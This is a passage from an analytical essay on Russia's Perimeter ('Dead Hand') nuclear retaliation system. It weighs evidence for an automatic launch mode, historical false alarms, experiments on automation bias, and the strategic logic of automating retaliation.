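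The investigators went further and concluded that Russia had reactivated the Dead Hand. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear security expert at Stanford University, told Danwatch that Russia was "probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation". Podvig quickly rejected this, saying "Nothing was ever deactivated" (The Insider, *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system*, 2026). On his own site, he argued that the bunker is only one of several reserve command posts, that maintaining one is normal for a nuclear state, and that the upgrade does not indicate "paranoia" in Moscow. He considered the Dossier Center's story the most detailed of the three and the only one that avoided the word "reactivation", and he disclosed that it had quoted him.

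His best evidence is a poster that the Dossier Center found about the history of the military unit that operates the bunker. According to the poster, work on a command post of "absolute" protection began with proposals in 1975–1980. In 1981 a government commission's decision led to technical plans for Grot as the backup central command post of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Construction started in 1982 and "continues to the present day".

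Podvig seems to be right about this. General Karakayev told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty, seven years before the large orders began. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in a Russian newspaper interview that the system was working and had been improved, though it could launch only the missiles that had survived an enemy's first strike. Both men were in a position to know, and their statements are hard to reconcile with a dormant system. But neither appears to have said whether a person gives the last order, so their statements do not help with that dispute.

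### A general's claim of an automatic mode

The new evidence on the human role comes from articles by Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, in the veterans' newspaper *Veteran Missileman*, rather than from the procurement records. The Moscow Times' *Для Путина на Урале построили «бункер Судного дня» на случай ядерной войны* (2026) reports that Khalin took part in creating Perimeter in the 1970s and led its modernisation from 2005 to 2010. Khalin dates the project to May 2005, when a classified decree from Vladimir Putin ordered a new control element. His team had tested it and sent it to Grot by 2010.

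In 2022 Khalin wrote that work was under way at Object 1335 to put the automated equipment on experimental combat duty. In a 2025 publication, a Colonel Andreyev wrote that the facility went on combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation. These statements and the procurement records form a fairly coherent sequence.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Construction of Object 1335 begins | Poster on the unit's history |
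| 2005 | Putin orders a new control element | Khalin |
| 2010 | The new equipment, after testing, goes to the bunker | Khalin |
| 2018–2024 | Large orders of steel, cement and cable | Procurement documents |
| 2022 | Preparations for experimental combat duty | Khalin |
| 2023 | The facility goes on combat duty | Andreyev |

The thirteen years between delivery and combat duty were probably needed to enlarge the bunker to house the new equipment. The older arrangements probably stayed in service during that time, which would also reconcile Andreyev's date with Podvig's phrase "never deactivated".

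Khalin says Russia's leaders now have the means to retaliate in both automated and automatic mode ("как в автоматизированном, так и в автоматическом режиме"). In 2026 he wrote that the facility had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

The Russian wording is some of the clearest evidence in this dispute. Khalin used the adjectives for "automated" and "automatic" side by side, so he must have meant two different modes. If he had used only one, a reader could suspect loose language. In Soviet technical usage, an "automatic" system runs without people. English translations easily blur the distinction. Podvig, in the post where he quotes Khalin, writes of an "automated mode" with "no further human input" and later calls the same thing "automatic".

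Khalin has first-hand knowledge of the equipment that his team developed, but he stopped leading the project in 2010, so his knowledge of what went on duty in 2023 may be second-hand. As an engineer writing for old comrades, he has some reason to present his work at its best, and as a Russian general, he has some reason to let foreigners think that retaliation is certain. But it's hard to see why he would invent a distinction between two modes for readers of a veterans' newspaper, many of whom would know whether it was real.

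Podvig disputes only that the claim is news, writing that the capability "existed back in the 1980s as well". Twenty years earlier, in the comments under his post on Belyakov, he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'".

The two statements are partly about different things. In 2006 Podvig defined Perimeter narrowly, as rockets that carry an order somebody else has given. In 2026 he was discussing the rules of the whole command system. He argues that sensors can check everything those rules require after the preliminary command, so the system could in principle run from then on with no further human act.

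Some doubt remains, because Podvig infers that an automatic mode existed from rules that a machine could follow, without citing a document showing that a machine was connected to follow them. His 2001 chapter had said that the designers' automatic option was probably never deployed. Belyakov's paper also fits badly, since he asked for someone to create an automatic system in 1985, which would be strange if operators already had one and needed only to switch modes. Perhaps the equipment existed and he was asking for a policy and a formal procedure, or perhaps the modernisation after 2005 added something that the Soviet system did not have. Khalin's account is good evidence for an automatic mode today, but the claim about the 1980s rests on Podvig's inference.

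Podvig thinks the dispute has little practical importance at a reserve command post, because an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on works much like a wire connecting the light to the key. Whether that is true depends on what the officer is able and willing to do.

### Responses in Russia

The Kremlin did not reply to the investigators' questions. Two Russian state outlets responded to the story but contradicted each other.

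Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, summarised the findings without denying them. Marina Yesina's article there, *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (2026), also describes an autonomous control system that uses AI-based software to decide whether to launch the command rockets. The system takes in data from early-warning radars and from seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors, and it can conclude that a nuclear strike has taken place and act without a command from the defence ministry. In another variant, the leaders start a timer, and the system acts unless someone switches the timer off in time.

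Yesina's article deserves very little weight, even though it appeared in a government newspaper and, if accurate, would be the most official confirmation of automatic launch. Yesina gives no source for the passage, and both variants closely resemble descriptions that have circulated on Russian military websites for years. According to Podvig's book, the designers abandoned the timer variant. The article also quotes a developer called "Vladimir Yarynin", apparently Valery Yarynich with both names wrong.

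Sputnik Serbia, part of a Russian state media network, published the opposite view two days later. In Olivera Ikodinović's article, *Тајни бункер, „мртва рука“ и ново руско нуклеарно оружје* (2026), the Russian analyst Leonkov says Perimeter does not fit Russia's current nuclear doctrine. In his view, the doctrine provides for a response as soon as someone attempts a nuclear attack on Russia, and also after a massive conventional attack, so Russia has no real need for a fully automated system that waits until its leaders are dead.

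Leonkov argues from what Russia needs and offers no evidence about the equipment. His argument isn't strong, because a doctrine that lets leaders respond early doesn't help if an attack kills them before they respond, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter for that case. The argument is also hard to reconcile with statements by former and serving commanders that the system is on duty.

### Whether Russia uses the automatic mode

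Evidence that the mode exists does not establish that Russia would use it. The main witnesses and documents divide as follows.

| Source | Kind of evidence | Able to launch with no further human act? | Set to do so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belyakov, 1985 | Document | Implies that nobody had yet built such a system | No, as of 1985 |
| Blair, 1993 | Interviews with unnamed insiders | Yes, apart from a small team's "mechanical procedures" | Only after the General Staff activates it |
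| Yarynich, 2009 | First-hand testimony | No; the high command rejected such designs | Not applicable |
| Podvig, 2006 | Inference, with Belyakov's document | No | No |
| Podvig, 2026 | Inference from the system's rules | Yes, since the 1980s | Not in the Soviet period |
| Khalin, 2022–2026 | First-hand testimony | Yes | Does not say |

Nearly all the detailed accounts agree that the system cannot order a launch in peacetime, because someone must activate it first. The plan for a crisis is uncertain. UNITED24 Media's *Putin's Secret Mountain Bunker Is Key Node in Russia's "Dead Hand" Nuclear System* (2026) notes that the investigators' documents contain no evidence that the present system has ever operated in fully automatic mode. Khodorkovsky reports the same view from Podvig about the Soviet system. The lack of evidence means more in the Soviet case, because researchers have at least some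 internal papers and a witness who said that the high command had rejected fully automatic designs. It means much less for the present system, because orders for cement and cable would look the same whichever mode the operators had selected, and an order to select a mode would be very closely guarded.

Automatic mode may not be the normal plan. Soviet commanders could have adopted it but, according to Yarynich, refused more than once. The new bunker also has quarters for people on combat duty, which suggests that they have a part in the decision. On the other hand, an automatic mode was built and tested, and Khalin presents it as an achievement. Russia may keep it as a fallback in case the crew is dead or cannot act, but this is a guess, and nobody in a position to know has said so publicly.

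### Who could choose it

Published accounts differ on whether the supreme commander, the General Staff or some other high official activates the system. Under Belyakov's proposal, the top levels of command would switch on the automatic system in a crisis. Khodorkovsky, explaining Khalin's claim, writes that the leadership would first have to put the system into automatic mode. No published account suggests that the officers in the bunker could select automatic mode themselves, though none rules it out.

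Podvig's reading of Belyakov offers a plausible mechanism. He presumes that under the 1985 proposal, leaders would have issued the preliminary command when the crisis began, without waiting for the warning system to detect missiles, and that from then on the system would have needed only confirmation of an attack. A command issued after a detected launch leaves the system armed for the half hour or less that the missiles are in flight, but one issued at the start of a crisis might leave it armed for days or weeks. A false reading that coincided with a loss of communications would be much more likely over that longer period.

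The person with formal authority to order a launch may not be the one who decides. Andrian Danilevich, a colonel-general who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990, told Hines and colleagues that Leonid Brezhnev was very weak on military decisions and left them to his defence minister. In exercises, Danilevich said, Brezhnev trembled when he had to decide about nuclear weapons. Brezhnev led the Soviet Union for most of the years in which engineers were designing and first testing Perimeter. The choice was formally his, but in a real crisis the defence minister or the General Staff might well have made it for him. Danilevich was describing the 1970s from memory, in an interview that survives only as notes, and his account may not apply to Putin at all.

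Podvig thinks this earlier stage matters more than the key in the mountain. He is most concerned about automation in how Russia assesses early-warning data and issues the preliminary command, steps that machines already carry out in part. If the preliminary command put the system into automatic mode, whoever issued it would have made the last human decision, possibly based on a computer's report and before any bomb had exploded.

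## What a person at the last step contributes

An officer at the end of a launch procedure makes it safer only if he would sometimes refuse. The best measure of this human check is the probability *r* that he refuses when the launch prompt is false. If a false prompt has probability *q* during a crisis, the chance of a mistaken launch is *q* × (1 − *r*). An officer who always complies has an *r* of zero, so the risk is the same as with a circuit in his place. An officer who refuses nine false prompts out of ten cuts that risk to a tenth.

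The state that employs the officer also cares how often he would refuse a genuine order. An officer who refuses every order prevents all mistaken launches but makes retaliation impossible. One who decides by tossing a coin halves both the risk of a mistaken launch and the chance of retaliating after a real attack. To do better than the coin, he has to tell false prompts from genuine ones, which requires either information the machine doesn't have or better use of the same information.

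Estimating *r* for a nuclear command post is hard. The false prompts that reach the last step have passed every earlier check, so they will tend to be the most convincing. A second officer may also help less than expected. Two people who each catch nine errors in ten would together miss only one in a hundred if they judged independently, but two people looking at the same display will probably miss the same errors. An officer who is good at spotting a faulty sensor may also do much worse against false readings that a hostile AI has made to look right.

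### The key and the red light

Podvig compares the officer in a reserve command post to a wire, in effect claiming that *r* is close to zero there. If the policy is to launch whenever the red light comes on, the officer has nothing to decide.

Podvig worries more about automation at the warning stage, including in the United States, where machines also do part of the assessment. He applies the same test to the people at this stage, who may also add nothing if they act by rote.

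There is good reason to care more about the earlier stage, when people assess a warning. They usually have other sensors to consult, colleagues to telephone and some idea of whether a war is likely. Their *r* can be high, so replacing them with software could lose a lot. An officer sealed in a mountain has much less to go on, so replacing him loses less.

The argument assumes that the officer would treat the light as sufficient, but Podvig has been less sure of that. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), he wrote that it is unknown how much autonomy the operators of a reserve command post would have, and that the Soviet procedure still required "an overall assessment of the situation" by someone in the chain of command, even after contact with the leaders was lost. An officer who has to make that assessment does more than pass on a signal, provided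 that he is willing to act on his own judgment.

### False alarms at the warning centres

The American false alarms of June 1980 are Podvig's main evidence that people can follow a procedure even when they disbelieve the data. He reconstructed them in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), using declassified documents. NORAD, the command that analysed data from all the American warning sensors, constantly sent a message to other command centres to check the circuits. The message gave the number of incoming missiles, which should have been zero, but a 47-cent computer chip was randomly inserting the digit 2.

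At 2:25 in the morning on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. The false numbers reappeared on other displays, and the command centres held a conference call. According to a Senate report, everyone on the call was convinced that the data were wrong. A duty officer at the Pentagon still upgraded it to a "threat assessment conference", and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

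Three days later, the fault appeared again while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft a second time and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other centres had finished their call.

Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The operators could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack, but they still gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. He suggests that a checklist option for not trusting the equipment might have helped. He also asks what would have happened if the display had shown an assessment generated by AI software. Calling NORAD helped in 1980 because NORAD could look at the sensors, but a call may not settle whether an attack is real if the people who answer don't know how the software reached its result.

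This evidence is weaker than it looks. Starting engines is a reversible precaution, and nobody convened the highest-level conference, which would have brought in the president. The operators complied with low-stakes steps while believing the alarm was false. They might well have refused a more consequential one, but the incident never reached that point.

The best-known example of a person overruling a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was in charge at the command centre for the early-warning satellites when the computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile and, a few minutes later, several more. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false. An investigation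 reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting conditions.

Podvig thinks the popular account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, is exaggerated. The original alarm had apparently already passed automatically up the chain to the General Staff, which received such alarms with some regularity. He finds no evidence that the officers there were preparing to treat it as real, and thinks they would probably have recognised the error without Petrov's report. If they had believed it, the most they could have done was transmit the preliminary command, and the leaders would then have waited for explosions.

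Chatham House, the British policy institute, makes the more modest claim that Petrov defused a situation that could have led to a preliminary command. This is compatible with most of what Podvig says, and it would still be a real contribution. Podvig notes that the threshold for issuing the preliminary command "is not prohibitively high", since it isn't a launch order. But the command also lets a reserve command post launch without the leaders, so preventing a mistaken one removes a condition for a mistaken launch.

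Petrov was at the first step and had several levels of command above him, so his case is little direct evidence of how an officer at the last step would act. His reasons for doubting the warning are more informative. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real American attack would involve far more than a handful of missiles, and that a new warning system could easily be wrong.

Other Soviet officers also caught errors by looking beyond their own screens. In January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

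In January 1995, Russian radar operators raised an alarm over a research rocket that Norway had launched to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had given notice of the launch, but it probably never reached the operators. They could have dismissed the alarm if they had known, so what a person can contribute at a console depends partly on what other people have told him.

### An order that most units ignored

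The erroneous preliminary command that Yarynich recorded is the only known case in which many Soviet command posts received the same false order at once. It was less dramatic than Podvig's short 2026 retelling suggests. Podvig explains in his 2025 paper that Yarynich used the term "preliminary command" in a different sense. The order, sent in the mid-1970s, told units to raise their alert level, as they would in a crisis, but did not unlock the launch system.

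A technical malfunction generated the order automatically, and it apparently went to the whole command chain of the Strategic Rocket Forces, about thirty command centres. Podvig doesn't explain how the crews at all but one of them recognised the mistake, but the lack of a crisis at the time presumably helped.

Treating each centre as a separate test gives an *r* of 29 out of 30, or about 97%, which is very good for any human check. But the protection depends on how the centres are arranged. One refusal stops an order that has to pass through several people in turn, but if many posts receive the same order and any one of them can act, one compliant officer is enough to carry it out. With thirty independent posts that each refuse 29 times in 30, the chance that at least one obeys is about 64%.

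According to Podvig, Perimeter's preliminary command would authorise "at least one" reserve command post to launch. If Russia authorises several, an officer who refuses stops only his own post from launching.

### Trusting the system in combat

In March 2003, during the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a radar-seeking missile, and it seemed to be heading for the battery. The battery received no friendly identification signal from it. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired.

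The British defence ministry's inquiry found several human and technical causes. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and lacked wider information about friendly aircraft in the area. The inquiry thought that better information would have made them more likely to identify the Tornado. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

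A person could have refused here, but the system still behaved almost as if it were automatic. The crew had a plausible but wrong classification, a short deadline and almost no outside information.

Rejecting a machine's judgement can be as deadly as accepting it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overrode it. A Perimeter command post has a protection that the Vincennes lacked, because the procedure requires the machine's conditions to be met as well as the officer's consent.

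### Experiments with soldiers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it too readily. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from a nine-country survey run in 2022, all of whom had attended university and were no older than 25.

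Each participant had to decide whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was often hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied three things:

- whether the recommendation came from an AI system or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested
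- whether the recommendation was right

Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. The paper's text puts the rates at 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while its summary tables give 14% and 23%, and the difference isn't explained. By the text's figures, cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't, and whether the adviser was a person or an AI system made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public and trust automated advice more appropriately, and they suggest military education and exposure to AI as possible causes.

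Skill is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing, and people who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The switching rates also aren't estimates of *r*, since they include rounds in which the advice was right or agreed with the first answer. An officer in a bunker would have nothing like the picture of the aircraft to check the advice against.

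A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of an AI system for choosing military targets. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, participants became less averse and evaluated the advice more carefully.

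If reluctance grows with the number of people who would die, an officer asked to fire a nuclear arsenal should be very reluctant. But soldiers who know that researchers are watching may behave differently than they would in a real war. A reader commenting on Schneier's post quotes the study's discussion of reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. According to another reader's summary of the study's tables, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. An officer who believes that his country has just been destroyed is likely to feel very vengeful.

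Reliable equipment may also make operators worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This fits Podvig's Soviet cases, in which he thinks operators dismissed false alarms partly because they knew the equipment was unreliable. Operators of a modernised warning system that rarely fails would have less practice at doubting it.

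### The officer in the bunker

Yarynich believed in the human check. When Thompson asked him what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake and a power cut together convinced the system that war had begun, he replied that there would still be at least one human hand to prevent a launch. Thompson pointed out that this person would be a soldier alone underground, trained to follow checklists and surrounded by evidence that the enemy had just killed everyone he knew, and asked whether any officer in that position wouldn't launch. Yarynich shook his head and said, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

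His honest answer supports both sides. He had helped build the system and offered the officer as its safeguard, but he could not promise that the officer would refuse to launch. He could not promise a launch either, so he evidently did not think the job was mechanical.

The argument for keeping the officer is that he has context and a conscience, which sensors do not. Context helps him tell a false prompt from a genuine one. He may know that no serious crisis preceded the alarm, or that the sensors recorded only one explosion. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate against a single detonation, presumably treating it as an accident. An officer could reason the same way, but a simple sensor threshold could not. An officer whose conscience won't let him kill millions of people when his own country is already lost will refuse whether or not the attack is real.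 His refusal still prevents a mistaken launch, but a government that wants certain retaliation will see it as a defect.

Some people have refused, as in the cases of Petrov and the 29 command centres. But a crew that is cut off and working from a checklist would be in a very different position.

| Case | Someone else to ask | Other evidence to check | Reason to expect an attack | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
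| American command centres, 1980 | Yes | Satellite and radar data | Procedures assumed that one could come at any minute | Raised the alert, and fired nothing |
| Petrov, 1983 | Yes | Visual picture from the satellites | Tense period, but no immediate crisis | Reported a false alarm |
| Soviet units, mid-1970s | Probably | Unknown | Apparently none | One of about thirty obeyed |
| Patriot crew, 2003 | Only through a relay | Very little | Strong | Fired |
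| Crew of a reserve command post | Lost, by definition | Probably very little | Very strong | Unknown |

The Patriot case is the closest match to the bunker. Its crew was poorly connected, expected to be attacked and had a machine's classification that fitted those expectations. Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning would mostly be missing in the bunker, because the preliminary command would normally mean the leadership already took the threat seriously, and the loss of contact would itself look like proof of an attack. The mistaken alert order is a weak comparison for the same reason. The 1980 alarms are relevant in one respect, because trained people continued through a procedure after they had stopped believing the data behind it.

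Several differences from the Patriot case favour refusal. The Patriot crew fired to save themselves and had about a minute to decide, whereas launching after an attack saves nobody in the bunker, and the officer may have longer to think. A nuclear launch would also do far more harm, and the Israeli experiments suggest that people hesitate more as the harm grows.

Much would depend on the officers' instructions. Yarynich stressed that the people in the bunker "can" launch, which sounds like permission rather than a standing order, and an officer who only has permission can decline without disobeying anyone. Nobody outside Russia seems to know which applies today, or whether the automatic mode that Khalin describes would leave the officer any choice. From the evidence, I would tentatively put *r* well below the 97% of the mid-1970s and probably above zero. Even an *r* of 20% would prevent one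 in five of the mistaken launches that a circuit would carry out.

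## Why a state might automate retaliation

An officer who might refuse to launch protects against mistakes but also makes retaliation less certain. A government may want certainty to convince an enemy that an attack will bring retaliation, regardless of what anyone wants by then. It may also want to convince its own leaders of this, so that they feel able to wait when a warning is doubtful. Deterring an enemy in this way requires a public system that nobody can stop. A system meant to reassure leaders can be secret, and they must be able to switch it off again.

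### A threat that nobody can call off

A country that has suffered a devastating nuclear attack gains very little by firing back. Retaliation would kill millions of people without saving its own, and it might provoke further strikes. An enemy may therefore suspect that the survivors would not retaliate. One argument for automation is that it would remove this doubt.

1. Once an attack has happened, retaliating does the victim no good.
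2. The enemy knows this, so it may doubt that the victim would retaliate.
3. An active automatic system fires when its conditions hold, whatever anybody then wants.
4. The enemy knows that the system exists, that it is on and that nobody can stop it.
5. The enemy can avoid setting it off, and would rather do so than face destruction.

If all five hold, the enemy does not attack and the system never fires.

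The idea is much older than Perimeter. In a radio broadcast in February 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard described hydrogen bombs that could cover the world in radioactive dust. According to Thompson, Szilard thought that a state close to defeat might halt an invasion by threatening to set them off. Ten years later Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described a hypothetical Doomsday Machine in his book *On Thermonuclear War*. It could destroy all human life, and a computer would trigger it if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, proof against accidents and controllable. The machine was frightening and inexorable, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a failure would kill far too many people.

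The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a threat can work even if it is not certain to be carried out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" and gave the example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can move closer to the edge, where he might slip. The other may then give in. A nuclear state can create a similar risk by putting its forces on high alert or giving launch authority to junior officers. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that somebody must still decide to fire under all these arrangements, unless the equipment fails. Automation could remove that decision.

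The claim that nobody can stop the system is weak, because people have to design it and switch it on, and they can usually build in an override. An enemy who knows about the override may expect the leader to use it. The leader could have it removed, but the danger of having no override reportedly helped put Soviet designers off their early automatic plan. The override matters a great deal when a living leader tries to use automation to keep other countries out of a war, but much less after a successful decapitation strike, when the people who could have used it are dead.

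### How certain retaliation has to be

How much automation would add to deterrence depends on how likely retaliation is without it and on what the attacker stands to gain or lose. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if its victim does not retaliate and loses *L* if it does, and that the probability of retaliation is *p*. Attacking is worthwhile only if *p* is less than *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the loss is 99 times the gain, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter. An officer who would refuse nine genuine orders out of ten still leaves a 10% chance, so replacing him with an automatic system should not change the attacker's decision.

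The threshold rises if the attacker fears that it will soon be attacked itself. Let *q* be the probability that it will suffer the same loss *L* even if it holds back. Attacking is then worthwhile if *p* is less than (*G* + *qL*) / (*G* + *L*). With *q* at one half and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold rises from 1% to just over 50%, so an officer who would probably refuse to retaliate is no longer enough to deter an attack. Real leaders don't reason this neatly, and few could put a number on *q*. Still, the calculation suggests that making retaliation certain is most valuable in a severe crisis, which is also when a false alarm would be most believable.

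### The secrecy puzzle

An automated retaliation system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The plot of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) depends on this, because the Soviet Union in the film has built a doomsday device but not yet announced it. The real Soviet government did not tell Washington or its own chief arms negotiator about Perimeter. The United States, however, told the Soviets all about the airborne command posts that could order US retaliation, according to Thompson.

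He attributes the Soviet silence partly to fear that the Americans would learn how to disable the system. That fear was reasonable, since Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which many players who had found a cyber vulnerability in an opponent's nuclear command system exploited it. But a government can announce that a system exists without explaining how it works, so fear of sabotage does not fully explain the silence. Soviet officials also understood the value of publicity, because Belyakov's 1985 proposal for a fully automated system included notifying the adversary. Perhaps they saw less need to advertise Perimeter because the Americans already expected some retaliation, but this is a guess.

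Announcing an automatic system would deter an enemy only if the enemy believed the announcement. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that automation consists largely of software, whose effects are hard to demonstrate before a war. They adapt Herman Kahn's 1965 comparison with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window where his opponent can see it. A state that automated its retaliation but couldn't prove it would be like a driver who tore out the wheel and kept it inside the car, leaving himself unable to swerve and his opponent no more frightened than before.

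A state might also claim to have an automatic system that it doesn't have. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, write that governments are very unlikely to share the source code, and that bluffing would offer the benefits of automation without the danger. They think an enemy might still believe the claim if the state was losing a war, if its ruler was known to distrust his generals, or if intelligence agencies found supporting evidence. Recent progress in AI also makes the claim more technically plausible. They think a reasonable chance that the claim is true might be enough to make the enemy more cautious, as in Schelling's argument. But a successful bluff could also persuade the enemy to build a real automatic system.

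Yarynich came to oppose the secrecy around Perimeter, telling Thompson in 2009 that it was "nonsense" not to talk about it. He suggested that the system could deter future enemies if they knew about it, though he maintained that deterrence had not been its original purpose.

### Waiting out a doubtful alarm

Yarynich and the former space official Zheleznyakov both said the Soviets built Perimeter to restrain themselves. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", who could be sure of revenge whatever happened.

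Perimeter was meant to help a leader faced with an ambiguous radar signal. Thompson writes that after American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between detection and impact. If the leader waits and the attack is real, he may be dead before he can give an order. If he fires and the signal was a false alarm, he has started a nuclear war. With Perimeter switched on, he can wait, because retaliation no longer depends on his survival. Explosions on Soviet soil are much easier to confirm than distant launches, and if none come, the system stands down. Yarynich said the Soviets had the system "to avoid a tragic mistake."

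If Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders, that would explain its secrecy, because only they had to know about it. Horowitz and colleagues repeat this account of its purpose, which they attribute to former Soviet officers, and say the system was meant to relieve the pressure to "use or lose" nuclear weapons.

The evidence that Perimeter was built to prevent a premature launch is thin. Both men were speaking about 25 years later, and Yarynich was proudly describing a system he had helped build. Thompson cites no Soviet document that gives this purpose. The Pershing missiles cannot have been the original reason either, since work on the system reportedly began in the 1970s. Ride-out retaliation was also already the main Soviet option, since the early 1970s by Podvig's account, so Soviet leaders were supposed to wait even before Perimeter existed. The system may still have made waiting easier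 to accept.

Even if the designers did intend it, the effect depends on several things:

- The leaders have to know about the system and trust it more than they trust their own chances of surviving.
- Enough weapons must survive. Perimeter can deliver an order after the leaders are dead, but it cannot protect a missile in its silo, so a general who fears losing the missiles still has a reason to fire early.
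- The leaders must care about being able to retaliate more than about limiting the damage. If they believe that firing first would destroy many enemy missiles before launch, a guarantee of revenge gives them no reason to wait.
- Switching the system on must be safe and reversible.

The last condition is doubtful. If leaders switch Perimeter on by issuing the preliminary command, waiting also means authorising a reserve command post to launch without them. A leader who does this after every doubtful signal would swap a small risk of launching by mistake himself for a small risk that the system will. Waiting is probably still safer, because a mistaken launch would then require false signs of explosions and a loss of communications as well as a false radar track. That advantage shrinks if he leaves the system on for weeks.

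Leaders who are confident that they could retaliate after any surprise attack feel able to wait out an alarm, but the same confidence may also lead them to take more risks in a crisis. Neither Yarynich nor Zheleznyakov seems to have addressed this.

The two arguments favour different designs.

| | Convincing the enemy | Restraining one's own leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Essential | Unnecessary |
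| A way to switch the system off | Weakens the threat | Needed after a false alarm |
| Best trigger | Whatever the state wants to prevent | Confirmed nuclear explosions |
| An officer who might refuse | Weakens the threat | Makes waiting less reassuring |

The last row is awkward for Yarynich, who defended Perimeter both as a guarantee of revenge and as a system in which a human could stop a launch. The more likely that human is to stop a launch, the less a nervous leader can rely on the guarantee. Someone who accepts Yarynich's case for restraint therefore has some reason to prefer automatic mode.

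Either argument appeals most to states that doubt their forces would survive an attack. Horowitz and colleagues expect such states to accept more risk from automation than a country like the United States, which is confident that it could strike back. A regime that fears a coup might also automate to keep control in the hands of a few trusted people. Schwartz and Horowitz add states that are losing a conventional war and want to threaten their way out of it. (American advocates of automation rely more on the shrinking time for a decision.)

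### Testing automated threats on MPs and the public

Nobody has used an automated nuclear threat in a real crisis, so there is no record of whether one would work. Schwartz and Horowitz studied the question in three preregistered survey experiments in Britain. They surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. The MPs surveyed matched the House of Commons fairly closely by party, with 67% from Labour compared with 61% in the full house.

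All the participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, and does not mention nuclear weapons. In the other versions, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. He either keeps control of that decision or announces that AI systems will launch automatically when early-warning sensors detect the attack. British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

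Members of the public read the first version and then one of the two nuclear threats. The MPs read all three versions, with the two nuclear threats in random order. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured how credible the threat was. They also said whether Britain should cross it, which measured how effective the threat was.

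In the first public sample, explicit nuclear threats raised the share who thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not, if NATO crossed the line, from 35% to 56%. They lowered support for crossing it from 54% to 45%. Automating the threat had a further effect. The average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points higher than when Putin kept control, and 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9%.

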